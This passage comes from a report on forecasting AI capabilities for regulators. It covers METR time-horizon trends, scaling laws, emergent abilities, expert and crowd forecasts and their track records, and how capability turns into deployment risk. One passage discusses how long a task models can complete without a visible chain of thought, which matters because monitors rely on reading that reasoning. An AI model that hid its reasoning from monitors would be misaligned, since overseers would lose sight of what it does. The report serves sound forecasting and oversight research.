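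The interval doesn't account for some errors. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human timings were consistently off by as much as individual engineers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). A 20% cut delays each date in the table by about a third of a doubling, or one to two months.

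The calculation extrapolates to longer tasks as well as later dates. METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and a work-month is 167 hours, more than five times as long. An agent with a 167-hour horizon would have to do a kind of work that METR had not tested.

### Comparing the lines with later measurements

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. By then the three lines had reached about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which seems to fit the fastest line best, but the estimate's wide interval contained all three.

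The horizon of Anthropic's next, more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, was even harder to estimate. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted it before METR had measured it. He fitted a line relating models' overall capability scores to their METR horizons, which accounted for about 98% of the variation among 14 recent models. The line predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and projected 87 hours for Mythos. These two informed projections differed more than fivefold, even though neither required guessing at future training methods.

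METR's measurement could not settle much either, because the lines moved far enough apart for a good measurement to distinguish them at about the time that METR's tasks could no longer provide one. When METR added an early version of Mythos to its results page on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 89-day line passes 16 hours in April 2026, the 131-day line in June and the 196-day line in October. By the start of December, the three lines are at roughly 97, 38 and 20 hours.

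The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 may fix this problem. Newsroom America's account of that update gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months instead of seven. Four months is close to METR's figure for models since 2023, so a law that referred to "the METR trend" without specifying the years would leave a court to choose between quite different rates.

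### Modelling the inputs

A forecaster can also start from the inputs to AI development. Models improve because developers use more compute and because they learn to use it better. Researchers call the second factor algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles in a year, developers can match last year's performance with half the compute. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives "effective compute", the amount that someone using the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance.

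Bengio and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. Training compute also grows fivefold each year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 30. Over three years, it would grow by a factor of 1,000 at the low rate and 27,000 at the high rate. Most of the forecaster's uncertainty about inputs comes from the efficiency estimate, because chips and data centres are much easier to count than the ideas that improve efficiency.

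Input models have one real advantage over a bare trend line: they can represent a change in causes. Suppose that physical compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency triples, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. Suppose also that horizons double every 131 days, which is 6.9-fold growth a year. If horizons are a fixed power of effective compute, that power must be about 0.71, because 15^0.71 is about 6.9. If money then runs short and physical compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold, horizons grow by 6^0.71, or about 3.6 times, and the doubling time lengthens to roughly 198 days. The true slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

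*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, argues that compute trends have predictive value because hardware economics constrain them and informed investors have bet their own money on them. This supports forecasts of the inputs. The "fixed power" in the example is much less well supported, and most of the research on scaling addresses it.

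### Predicting benchmark results from scale

The best-established regularity concerns a quantity that few users would recognise. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described the loss with a formula of this kind, known as a scaling law:

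L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" expresses a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to measurements. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper estimates α at 0.34, so making a model ten times as large divides the term A/N^α by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. A developer can fit the formula to small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one fairly well before paying to train it.

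However, loss doesn't directly measure capability, and a model with a slightly lower loss may be much better at chemistry or no better at all. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studies capability using the results of existing public models instead of training new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying scores capture most of the differences between them. Within a family of models, those scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the same S-shaped curve relates their scores to success on a harder task. The researchers used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do, including GPT-4 on some agent tasks.

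In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability. For their own forecasts, they predicted a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, from its release date, and then predicted its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that agents with only basic supporting software would solve 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it didn't account for the recent practice of letting models reason for longer before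 answering.

The gap between 54% and 87% comes from how well people equip the model, so knowing the training compute would not reveal it. The higher figure matters more to a regulator worried about misuse by skilled people, while the lower one may be closer to what an ordinary firm will get.

Such regularities also often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as using different text to measure the loss, could completely alter the pattern. A successful prediction on one benchmark is limited evidence that the method will work on another, so a regulator would need a separate check for each capability it wanted to project.

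### Sudden and smooth gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly succeeded. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, earlier scores would show no trend that warned of them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

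Suppose a model is tested on sums with five-digit answers, which are marked correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. Even if accuracy per digit improves gradually, the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that giving partial credit turned several famous jumps into smooth curves.

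Forecasters can track the smooth measure, but the harm that concerns regulators may depend on the all-or-nothing one. An agent that gets nine of ten switching steps right on the electricity grid may still black out a city. Forecasting when agents will complete the whole sequence requires measuring success at each step and knowing whether errors are independent, which they often aren't.

METR's formula implies that success on a task rises at a pace between a sudden jump and a gradual climb. For the hypothetical agent described earlier, whose β is 0.6, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% over about 7.3 doublings of the horizon. That takes almost four years at 196 days per doubling and less than two at 89 days. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's work as evidence that models surge from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding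 in a few years, and disputes that AI will overtake workers in this way. The dispute matters because a regulator who first notices a capability when models succeed at 10% of attempts has much longer to prepare if the rise is slow.

The choice of measure also affects the trend when there are no sudden jumps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought). This matters for safety because people who monitor models rely on reading that reasoning. The study found that task length doubled about once a year. At that rate, five doublings take about five years, compared with 15 months on METR's fastest trend line.

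### Asking experts and crowds

In the usual kind of survey, respondents give the probability that some event will happen by various years, and the researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, that date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, down from 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

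The 69-year gap between those two answers is hard to explain, even if firms take a long time to adopt machines that can already do everything. Sarma and colleagues note that changing a question's wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Prediction markets and compute-based models put broadly similar milestones in the 2030s. Someone who wanted to cite a particular date at a hearing could probably find a respectable survey question that produced it.

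Short-range questions about a named measure work better, because people know what they are forecasting and will soon find out if they were wrong. In January 2026, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. By March she thought over 100 hours more likely. Her method adjusts a trend line using expert judgment, which can add knowledge that the trend line doesn't capture, but can also add bias.

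Even this sort of question can become impossible to score. In an informal poll, about a dozen of METR's staff gave an average probability of 68% that the measured horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. They put the chance that anyone could settle the question at about 60%, because METR was running out of long tasks.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. Their argument has some merit, but the methods are less independent than they look. Cotra started from METR's trend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts after reading a METR estimate. Before reading it, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before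 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. If METR has misjudged the pace, several forecasts that appear separate will all be wrong.

### What could bend the line

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less. Five doublings then take 536 days instead of 655, but the formula also fits infinitely many doublings into 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, five of them take 800 days. The two cases differ by less than nine months over five doublings, but the gap grows with each further doubling. In a version of the AI Futures Project's model from around the start of 2026, changing the equivalent setting could move the predicted arrival of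 AI that takes over a developer's programming from 2028 to 2050.

One reason to expect some acceleration is that AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI adds to the labour available for research, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In a simplified version, each round of improvement produces r times as much improvement in the next. If r is 0.5, an initial gain eventually doubles and then stops growing. If r is 0.9, it grows tenfold before levelling off. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even if developers buy no more chips.

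Davidson thinks recent evidence considerably strengthens the link from capability to research labour. He is less sure about the link from labour to total effort, because researchers need compute to run experiments even if they have many AI assistants. Progress roughly doubled in speed without hitting this limit, which is evidence against economists who expected compute to hold back progress early, but it could still do so later. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover or use them until developers have more compute. He therefore thinks the evidence is a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

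The estimate behind his argument comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the worked example, if growth had followed the 131-day line until late November 2026 and then run at twice that pace, it would reach the work-month in April 2027 instead of September. A regulator whose rule relied on the older rate would lose almost five of the nine months it expected to have.

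Progress could also slow or level off. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that this will happen by 2030 because developers run short of data or energy. Money could run short as well. If the cost of the largest training run tripled each year from about $500 million today, it would reach $13.5 billion in three years and more than $120 billion in five. Developers have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they evidently expect to keep increasing their spending for a while, but they can't triple it every year for decades.

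A change in training method can produce a burst of growth that later fades. Reinforcement learning once used a small share of training compute. A method that uses 1% of training compute can expand a hundredfold before it uses all of it, and after that it can grow only as fast as total training compute does. If this explains why horizons have doubled faster since 2024, the 89-day trend is temporary, and growth should fall back towards the older rate. If AI-assisted research explains it, growth should continue at the current rate or speed up. METR's chart can't show which explanation is right, because both fit the rise so far.

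Naam's figures from inside OpenAI raise another possibility, that the trend changes for real work but continues at the same rate on tests. A regulator who tracked only the tests would miss the change.

### Errors that an interval leaves out

METR's intervals measure sampling error, which comes from testing these particular tasks and attempts instead of others like them. For the doubling time since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days. At those rates, a time horizon of 320 minutes would grow to one work-month between May 2027 and February 2028. The dates are calculated by assuming that growth is exponential and that 2023 is the right year to begin, so the range doesn't include the uncertainty in either assumption.

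METR's other doubling times, 89 and 196 days, both fall outside that interval. This is not a calculation error, because the interval covers only the slopes one might get from other tasks over the same years. It does not account for what statisticians call model uncertainty, which here is doubt about whether those years are the right guide to the next ones.

More testing reduces sampling error. When METR enlarged its task suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A thousand more tasks might narrow it much further, but a regulator would still have to choose whether to start the trend line in 2019 or 2024. More tasks also would not remove the problem Lewis raises, because whether a curve bends at all depends partly on the scale used to draw it.

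To turn the three lines into a forecast, someone has to decide how likely each is. Suppose a regulator wants the probability that agents reach a work-month by the end of 2027, and ignores the error in the starting point. The 131-day and 89-day lines reach a work-month by then, and the 196-day line doesn't. The probability is 67% if she thinks the three lines are equally likely, but 30% if she gives 70% to the 196-day line, the long-run rate, because recent growth looks like a burst. Both forecasts use the same METR data. They differ because the weights depend on a judgement about the causes of growth, which a developer's lawyer could reasonably dispute.

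The differences between METR's three doubling times matter more when the lead time is longer. Over six months, the doubling times multiply the horizon by about 1.9, 2.6 and 4.2, so the fastest gives a little over twice the slowest. An agency could write a rule with enough margin to cover that. Over the three years that the grid regulator needs, the multiples are about 48, 330 and 5,100. A rule with enough margin for a hundredfold disagreement would apply to either nearly every agent or almost none, so the regulator would do better to plan for several outcomes and shorten its lead time.

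## How past forecasts have fared

A regulator who wants to rely on a forecast needs to know how far off such forecasts usually are. Statistical intervals leave out mistakes in a forecaster's assumptions, so the regulator has to compare old forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have judged badly or had bad luck. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, she expects to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by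 saying 100%.

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at other probabilities. If she gives ranges that she thinks are 90% likely to contain the answer, about nine in ten should contain it. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella.

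A hit rate alone doesn't measure calibration. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 69 predictions its authors made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That would be a poor record if the authors had been 90% sure of each prediction, but a very good one if they had thought each was very unlikely.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

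In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. They had given scores that high a very low probability on both benchmarks. They slightly overestimated progress on a third, which tests whether a model can recognise images altered to fool it.

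The size of the MATH error depended on a coincidence. Researchers released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had released it a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Steinhardt then studied which improvements to the models were likely and made his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. Two good forecasts don't prove much, but they suggest that people can learn from a badly wrong forecast.

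A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the predictions. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

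| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

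The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

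Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but didn't beat the trend rule either. This is limited support for regulating by trends, because the rule did well partly on questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, and AI capability has not moved slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, so a regulator can't use scores on short-range questions to decide whose warnings about those risks to believe.

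Forecasters also missed in the same institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, with more obvious consequences for safety. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would reach certain capabilities and how these would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. A regulator who had timed a three-year rule-making process to finish in 2030 would have started it in 2027, about two years after the capability existed.

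### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecasts that proved too optimistic were about self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford announced that it would put fully autonomous cars into ride-hailing service in 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, on a small scale. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so the forecasters were right that the technology would work, but their timing was badly wrong.

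Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Software has become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, interpret them in light of the patient's history, and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

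None of these predictions came with a probability, two came from companies trying to sell cars, and people remember them because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters are too optimistic. They do illustrate the common mistake of assuming that a machine that performs well in a demonstration will soon do the whole job.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about a controlled experiment on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly divided 153 novices into a group with internet access and a group that also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed.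 Only 5.2% of that group did (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the group without AI (about five).

Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were the less accurate group on AI benchmarks. Parry and colleagues warn that the gaps between their groups are statistically noisy. Together, the two results don't give a regulator a simple rule for choosing whom to ask.

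In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

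The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, which gave it a lower score. Its score for time horizons is either 66% or 104%, because its original graph contained an error and didn't match its model.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that 65% was still too generous, because it came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted. The group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its forecast.

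### One year ahead

The best evidence on short-range forecasting comes from a survey that the AI Digest, an online publication, ran for 2025. Most of the 421 respondents reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
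| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

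On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. This is the closest the record comes to a known forecasting error that a regulator could plan around. But it applies only to existing benchmarks over a single year, and to a crowd's median forecast rather than one expert's opinion. The forecasters also had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

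The forecasters did less well on consequences. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to grow far more than it did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. That question was also weak because OpenAI itself decided the answer. The company removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast about the persuasion rating.

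Forecasts for 2026 have become outdated faster. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

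Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon (at 50% success) by the end of 2026, but seven weeks later she abandoned the forecast as too low. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The original forecast may never be scored properly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that, as of October, METR listed newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon.

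In August she reviewed ten other predictions she had made in January, using AI models for much of the checking. She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. She counted two of the easier tasks as achieved: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had probably also made a simple visual novel, and it seemed on course to make a short film. She couldn't tell whether an agent had yet organised a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced a publishable mathematics paper, but it was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding.

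She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Yet if her probabilities were well calibrated, about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones should be achieved by December, and in August she was on course for roughly that. Her probabilities may turn out to have been quite good even though she underestimated the pace.

In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November the group concluded that this had happened, based on a METR estimate with a wide margin of error. Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up had come five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. Early in the year, the scenario's forecast of how fast AI would speed up research had been one of its worst overestimates.

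### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of these forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, as in mathematics, virology and time horizons, and overestimated how quickly effects would follow outside the test, as with cars, radiologists and novices in a laboratory. However, two groups overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and almost everyone underestimated revenue. A regulator who moved every predicted date earlier to correct for past caution would probably improve her forecasts of benchmarks but might well worsen her forecasts of harm.

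The record is also skewed, because the long-range forecasts we can score today are mostly those that proved too slow. If a capability forecast in 2022 to arrive in 2035 has already arrived, we know the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that such a forecast was too fast until 2035 has passed. The virology forecast was wrong, but some of the same experts' other dates may prove too early, and those errors will take years to appear.

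For the same reason, it's hard to compare short-range forecasts with long-range ones fairly. The one-year forecasts for 2025 were much closer than the virologists' dates, but those for 2022 failed badly, and the panel's eight-month forecast in 2026 was nearly out of date within three weeks. A short range seems to help when progress is steady but not much when it speeds up. The grid regulator needs a probability for a specific capability three years ahead, from people who have made many such forecasts before, and no set of resolved forecasts tests that.

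### How many cases it would take

Suppose a forecaster gives each event an 80% chance, but such events happen only 60% of the time. Over ten independent forecasts, she still has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more right, which would hide her overconfidence. Over 100 forecasts, her chance of getting 80 or more right is negligible. Detecting even an error this large takes at least dozens of forecasts.

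AI forecasts also aren't independent of one another. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. This also makes a calibrated record weaker evidence of skill, because a forecaster who happened to be optimistic in 2022 would have done well on all four questions without necessarily understanding anything her rivals missed.

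A single unlikely event is weak evidence against a model. Something with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so the AI Futures Project's August model could have been sound. The group still started looking for the fault in its model, but reached no firm conclusion about where it lay.

### Panels that disagree by decades

There is so little to test forecasts against that forecasters can hold very different views without either side being proved wrong. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. Assuming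 that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects, yet multiplying the median expert's figures gives about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039. The different definitions therefore explain little of the gap between the forecasts, which would if anything be wider if both used the same milestone.

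Timing explains some of the disagreement between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel answered in the spring, before the METR estimate that led the project to revise its forecast. The larger disagreement is over whether AI that speeds up AI research will soon be able to do nearly everyone else's work as well. The panel's near-term forecast for time horizons was too slow, and the AI Futures Project was too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026, but neither record shows who is right about whole occupations.

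The wording of the question also affects forecasts. The RAND review puts the effect of wording within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, which is as long as the wait from today to the late 2030s. Strictly, the panel's 2050 forecast is for when most panellists will agree that the milestone has passed, so someone who expects the technology in 2040 and a long argument afterwards should give a date later than 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report on this panel after critics found an error connected with a similar question, which asked people to predict what the panel would say.

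Another reason for doubt, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that past forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast, although the data are limited. The panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are in that range, at 21 and 24 years away. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that uses a less demanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but if they can expect the next revision to go in the same direction as the last, they should already have made it.

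### Forecasts that change the outcome

Optimistic forecasts of AI can fulfil themselves by attracting investment, much like the hedging circle that Collingridge described among energy planners, and pessimistic ones can do so by driving it away. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent. It began in 1965 as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. Chip makers later built it into their industry's planning, and each company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend held for decades partly because the industry had organised itself to make it hold, so its success is a poor guide to how well trends hold when nobody is working to sustain them.

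Warnings can lead people to prevent what was predicted. If a government tightens its controls on synthetic DNA because experts predict an epidemic, and no epidemic follows, the experts will look wrong even if the controls prevented one. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast alongside a call to pause or slow frontier development. If governments and companies did as it asked, the AI it forecast would not arrive on the dates it gave.

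Tying rules to a measurement would also give developers a reason to influence it. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting results that might attract scrutiny. Instead, reported scores rose well past the forecast in 2025. But no legal duty depended on those scores, and companies might be less forthcoming if one did.

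Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how capable AI agents will be in 2029 if a licensing rule passes and how capable if it doesn't. This separates the forecast from the decision and is more useful to the person deciding. However, it means a track record takes even longer to build, because only the forecast for what actually happens to the rule can be scored.

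## From capability to risk in a deployment

The grid regulator ultimately wants to know how often agents will cause blackouts, which depends partly on how often operators use them and what happens when they go wrong. A simple version of the calculation has three parts:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful failure per use × average damage per failure

Exposure is the number of times a system is used. The chance of a harmful failure depends on reliability, which is how consistently the system succeeds at tasks it can do, including how often and how badly it fails. Capability is separate from these terms but can change all of them, sometimes raising one while lowering another.

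If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 switching actions, grid operators who let it take 1,000 actions a year should expect one accident a year. If its successor is ten times as reliable, and they therefore trust it with 100,000 actions a year, they should expect ten. The new agent is more capable and more reliable, but the expected harm is ten times as great. The operators could reduce that harm without changing the agent, for example by installing equipment that confines each fault to a few streets.

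Exposure also varies widely by region. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than a tenth. Capability trends can't explain this difference, because people in all these places can use much the same models.

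### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% time horizon is little help in judging an agent for a control room, where operators need it to succeed almost every time. METR's formula gives the horizon for any success rate. This example assumes that an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is 1.39 at an 80% success rate and 4.60 at 99%, which is 3.3 times as large.

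In the formula, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time the task's length halves. Cutting the length to a fifth takes 2.3 halvings, so reaching 99% takes 3.3 times as many, or about 7.7. Since 2^7.7 is roughly 200, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Odds of success | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
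|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | all of it | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1/5 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1/13 | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 1/200 | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | about 1/3,000 | 14 seconds |

If the curve kept this shape as models improved, the 99% horizon would grow as fast as the 50% horizon but stay 7.7 doublings behind it. The delay would be about four years at METR's long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, and a little under two years at 89 days per doubling. The capability trend would then give a regulator useful warning, because agents would succeed at a task half the time years before they succeeded at it 99% of the time.

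However, the high end of the curve is the least reliable part. The curve has only two parameters, and results on tasks that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail largely determine them. Small changes in those results have a large effect on the high end. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, the 99% horizon would be about 7 minutes, and if it were a sixth, the 99% horizon would be less than 2 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that an agent can even lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks, because its new successes flatten the whole curve.

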